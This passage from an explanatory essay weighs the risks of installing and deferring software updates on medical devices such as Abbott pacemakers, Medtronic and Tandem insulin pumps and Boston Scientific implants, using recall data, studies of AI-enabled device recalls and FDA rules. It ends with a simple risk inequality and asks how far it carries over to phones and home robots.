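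Abbott released similar firmware in 2018 for its implanted defibrillators, which can shock a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm. By November 2019, doctors had updated about 406,000 devices of both kinds worldwide. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) gives a complication rate of 0.032%, or about 130 patients. Most felt only discomfort from the backup pacing. About 16 needed further surgery. In the defibrillator cases, an existing hardware fault had kept the device from leaving backup mode. Abbott planned new software for the clinic's programming computer to detect the fault before starting an update.

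Even so, only about a quarter of active devices had the new firmware by then. Some doctors had advised against it. A doctor at the University of Kansas Health System said, "We do not encourage our patients to add the security patch," and argued that a new pacing problem was far more likely than a security breach. Abbott and the FDA continued to recommend the update for all eligible patients. The 2020 study that counted the replacements found that doctors were less likely to update the devices of patients who depended on pacing. It concluded that deferring the update was reasonable because there were no known attacks.

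A patient's dependence on pacing is a weaker reason to wait than it seems, because it makes both a failed update and an attack that stops the pacemaker more dangerous. A clinician with emergency equipment would be there if the update failed, but might not be there during an attack.

### Devices that could not take the update

In June 2019, Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 and several MiniMed Paradigm insulin pumps. Someone nearby could connect to one wirelessly and make it stop delivering insulin or deliver too much, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar. About 4,000 US patients may have been using them, according to the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019).

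Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with software, so it offered patients different ones. In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the FDA recommended replacing the pumps, although it knew of no injuries. It had advised against replacing the pacemakers, for which there was equally little evidence of harm. The main difference is that patients wear insulin pumps outside the body and can change them without an operation.

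The recall list suggests that computing power was not always the obstacle. For some Paradigm models, the recall covered only pumps with older software, so pumps of the same model with newer software were apparently safe. Yet Medtronic could not update the older ones.

While patients waited for a new pump, the FDA told them to protect themselves by keeping their current pump within their control, keeping its serial number private, watching their blood sugar closely and canceling any dose they had not requested. These precautions take little effort, but they only work if the patient is awake and paying attention.

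A few of Abbott's defibrillators could not accept new firmware either. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that doctors could switch off the devices' radio communication instead. This is the fourth position applied to an implant, and it has a medical drawback, because the radio also lets a clinic monitor the patient at home. In *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices*, Saxon, who chairs Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, cites studies in which patients with remote monitoring had fewer hospital stays and deaths.

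### A safety update with faults of its own

A fix that installs successfully can still introduce a new fault. Boston Scientific found in late 2024 that the batteries in some of its Accolade pacemakers could develop high internal resistance. Wireless communication then needed more power than the battery could supply, and the pacemaker could enter Safety Mode, a basic backup that is risky for some patients. In August 2025 the company released firmware that tested the battery and switched off wireless communication when the resistance was too high.

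By September, Boston Scientific had to warn doctors that the new firmware did not always switch off the radio completely, and that a magnet near the device could make it misread the battery test and switch off the radio needlessly. The company's engineers also found a fault that could freeze the battery reading, though no patient was known to have had it. A second update followed in March 2026, as part of a recall of more than 1.4 million devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again*.

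FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* warns that even after the second update, communicating with some of the devices through a wand in a clinic can still trigger Safety Mode. A battery alarm in the firmware may also be too sensitive, so doctors could operate to remove pacemakers that would have been fine. That is far more serious than the brief annoyance of a false alarm from a phone's monitor. The company is developing another update to improve the battery test.

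By 18 March 2026 the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries. These figures cover the whole battery problem, so they cannot show how much harm the first update caused or prevented.

### Harm from software on another device

A patient who declines an update can still be harmed by a change elsewhere in the system. In January 2017, months before the pacemaker firmware update, Abbott sent a security patch to the home monitors that communicate with its implants. The patch reached about 300,000 monitors within two months, and Saxon wrote in 2018 that it had caused no adverse events.

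Qian and colleagues later described a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator still had its old firmware. After the patch, her home monitor connected and disconnected several times in quick succession. The old firmware classified this as a possible attack and put the defibrillator into backup mode, which lowered its threshold for delivering a shock to 146 beats a minute. A month earlier, her heart rate had exceeded 150 during a long episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that her defibrillator was not there to treat. She received two painful shocks while sitting at home.

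The shocks were probably unnecessary, but backup mode kept no recording that could confirm this. The company followed about 83,000 defibrillators through home monitors, and roughly 250 of them (0.30%) had gone into backup mode for this reason. All had the old firmware. The new version responds to the same pattern by switching off the radio until a clinician checks the device.

Server changes can cause trouble too. In September 2024, Abbott moved the data for an implanted heart-pressure sensor to a cloud service. About 3.9% of one type of home unit reverted to outdated settings that could give wrong pressure readings, according to Abbott's *Product Advisories*. Checking a device remotely therefore avoids an installation on the device but requires one elsewhere.

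In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app because it drained the battery of an insulin pump and could shut the pump down. The app could crash and be restarted by the phone repeatedly, and each cycle used more of the pump's battery by increasing Bluetooth traffic. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 224 injuries and no deaths as of 15 April 2024.

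The underlying arithmetic is simple:

running time = energy in the battery ÷ average power

Suppose a pump normally runs for 120 hours on a charge and its owner charges it every four days (96 hours). If extra Bluetooth traffic raises its average power use by half, the pump stops after 80 hours, before its next planned charge, even though its battery and software haven't changed. A new monitor that frequently requests data from a wearable or implant could drain its battery the same way, so the monitor's maker has to test the energy use of both devices, including when the app crashes.

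Tandem's version 2.7.1 did not fix the problem for everyone, and version 2.8.2 followed on 20 August. In October, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), the company told users to delete the app, install version 2.8.2 and pair it with the pump again. The FDA attributes the fault to a change in software design. The pump uses predicted glucose levels to adjust insulin, but the app's crashes had nothing to do with those predictions.

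There were 2.6 injuries per 1,000 copies of the app, about five times the complication rate of Abbott's pacemaker update. The injuries differ in kind from the pacemaker complications, but an app update installed at home can injure people at a higher rate than a firmware update to an implant with a clinician watching.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 44 involved delays or loss of function. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice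 the share for all devices cleared by the same route, which does not require a trial on patients. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

The researchers then compared devices with and without reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patient data or in a prospective trial. After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020, they found that devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of the others would have one at that ratio.

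This does not prove that validation prevents recalls. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and the researchers suggest that investors may press them for faster launches. But large companies may also have more devices in use, which gives people more chances to notice a fault. The study also counts recalls of the whole device, including some for physical or biochemical hazards that an AI model is unlikely to have caused.

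The later *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices from authorisation until August 2024. Forty-three were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with no information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Incorrect use of a device was associated with a recall rate 3.33 times as high, with an even wider interval.

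For a retrofit, the timing matters more than the exact ratio. A pacemaker's installation failure usually appears within minutes, but faults in AI-enabled devices usually took a year or more to lead to a recall, so a maker that adds an AI monitor cannot judge it by its first week. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their figures don't measure how often AI updates go wrong.

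### US rules for updating medical AI

Makers have a reason to leave a faulty model alone if every change needs a new review. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2024) recommends that the plan include a detailed list of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance, which the agency reissued in August 2025, does not bind makers.

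A hypothetical program finds fractures in X-rays on a hospital scanner's own computer. The plan could allow retraining on images from more hospitals if the new model is no larger, misses no more fractures on a fixed test set and answers within two seconds on the oldest scanner in use. If the program is later found to miss fractures in children, the maker may be able to retrain it under the plan, but adding a separate guard model would probably fall outside it. The plan therefore suits the second position better than the first, and it helps least with safety measures nobody foresaw.

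The FDA must also enforce a legal duty to patch. The law, as published on govinfo, requires makers of internet-capable devices to provide patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" and for critical ones as soon as possible. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes this duty as lasting for the whole life of the device.

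The duty does not cover many older devices. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that it excludes applications made before 29 March 2023, unless the maker later changes the device in a way that needs a new review. The duty also concerns only security, so it does not cover a model that misses fractures when no attacker is involved. A maker can meet the duty by making a patch available, even if most patients never receive the patch, as with Abbott's.

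In February 2026 the FDA issued a new version of its cybersecurity guidance. According to the security company Blue Goat Cyber, makers should describe how a device receives updates and show, with tests under adverse conditions, that the process is secure and reliable. Such tests could reveal, before a device is sold, that it has too little memory or battery power for a later patch.

### Comparing the two risks

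Let *h* be the yearly chance that the existing fault harms someone, *e* the share of that harm that the update removes, and *T* the number of years the device will stay in use. Let *i* be the chance that installation causes harm and *n* the yearly chance of harm from new faults. If all these harms are equally serious, installing the update is better than never installing it when

*e* × *h* × *T* > *i* + *n* × *T*

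If they are not equally serious, each term needs a weight. A lost setting, for instance, should count for far less than an operation.

For Abbott's pacemakers, *i* was 9 in 220,500, or 1 in 24,500, counting only replacements. If a pacemaker has five years left and the update blocks every attack without introducing new faults, installing it is worthwhile when the yearly risk of an attack as harmful as a replacement operation exceeds 1 in 122,500, or about four such attacks a year across 465,000 pacemakers.

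There were no known attacks. By the testing rule used for retrained models, a year without an attack on 465,000 devices would put each device's risk in that year below 1 in 155,000, with 95% confidence. On security grounds alone, the doctors who chose to wait had a reasonable case. But the calculation assumes that someone would recognise an attack and that the risk would stay the same the following year. Researchers had already demonstrated an attack publicly. If someone had released the code, the risk could have risen within days, while Abbott's worldwide programme updated only about 17,000 devices a month.

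Most patients can also install the update later, and the comparison then changes. Waiting for a time *t* makes sense if

*e* × *h* × *t* < the fall in risk from installing later

Abbott expected its new programming software to cut the rate of additional surgery from 4 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. If that software was six months away, waiting for it was better only when the old firmware's yearly risk of equally serious harm was below 4 in 100,000. In defibrillators with home monitors, unwanted switches to backup mode alone occurred at about 86 in 100,000 a year, assuming the 0.30% built up over three and a half years. Doctors can usually reverse these switches, but waiting was the wrong choice if more than about one in 20 did as much harm as surgery.

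A maker rarely knows *n* in advance. Boston Scientific's first update would have looked worthwhile if *n* were assumed to be zero. A cautious maker can instead calculate how large *n* would have to be to cancel the benefit, then check whether its tests could have detected a fault that common.

### Where the comparison fails for phones and robots

A patient cannot switch off a pacemaker while waiting for a safer update, but the owner of a phone or home robot can usually switch it off, or the maker can disable the dangerous function. The realistic alternative to a risky update is then a restricted device with an *h* close to zero, and the main harm from waiting is lost use. This favours waiting for a safer update for robots that lift or cut things, unless someone depends on them, such as a disabled person who needs the robot to get out of bed.

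Replacing a phone or robot is also easier than replacing a pacemaker because it doesn't require surgery. The surgery was the strongest reason for leaving Abbott's pacemakers in place, so Medtronic's pumps are the closer precedent.

The risk of updating and the risk of waiting may fall on different people. A pacemaker patient bears nearly all of both risks, so it makes sense for the patient to decide with a doctor. But a robot's owner who postpones an update to keep a favourite feature may be endangering a visiting child, so the inequality gives the wrong answer if it includes only the owner's losses.

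Implants also receive firmware one at a time, with a clinician checking the result and a purpose-built backup mode. A phone maker can update millions of devices overnight, and a shared fault may harm many people before anyone reports it. Because these failures are not independent, the average failure rate can be low even when there is a small chance of a very large accident. Releasing the update in stages limits this risk.

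Finally, the makers of phones and robots seldom have figures like Abbott's. Abbott could forecast *i* because it had installed firmware in similar implants before, and doctors had reported what went wrong. A new kind of monitor on a household robot has no such history, and an owner whose robot behaves slightly worse after an update may never report it.
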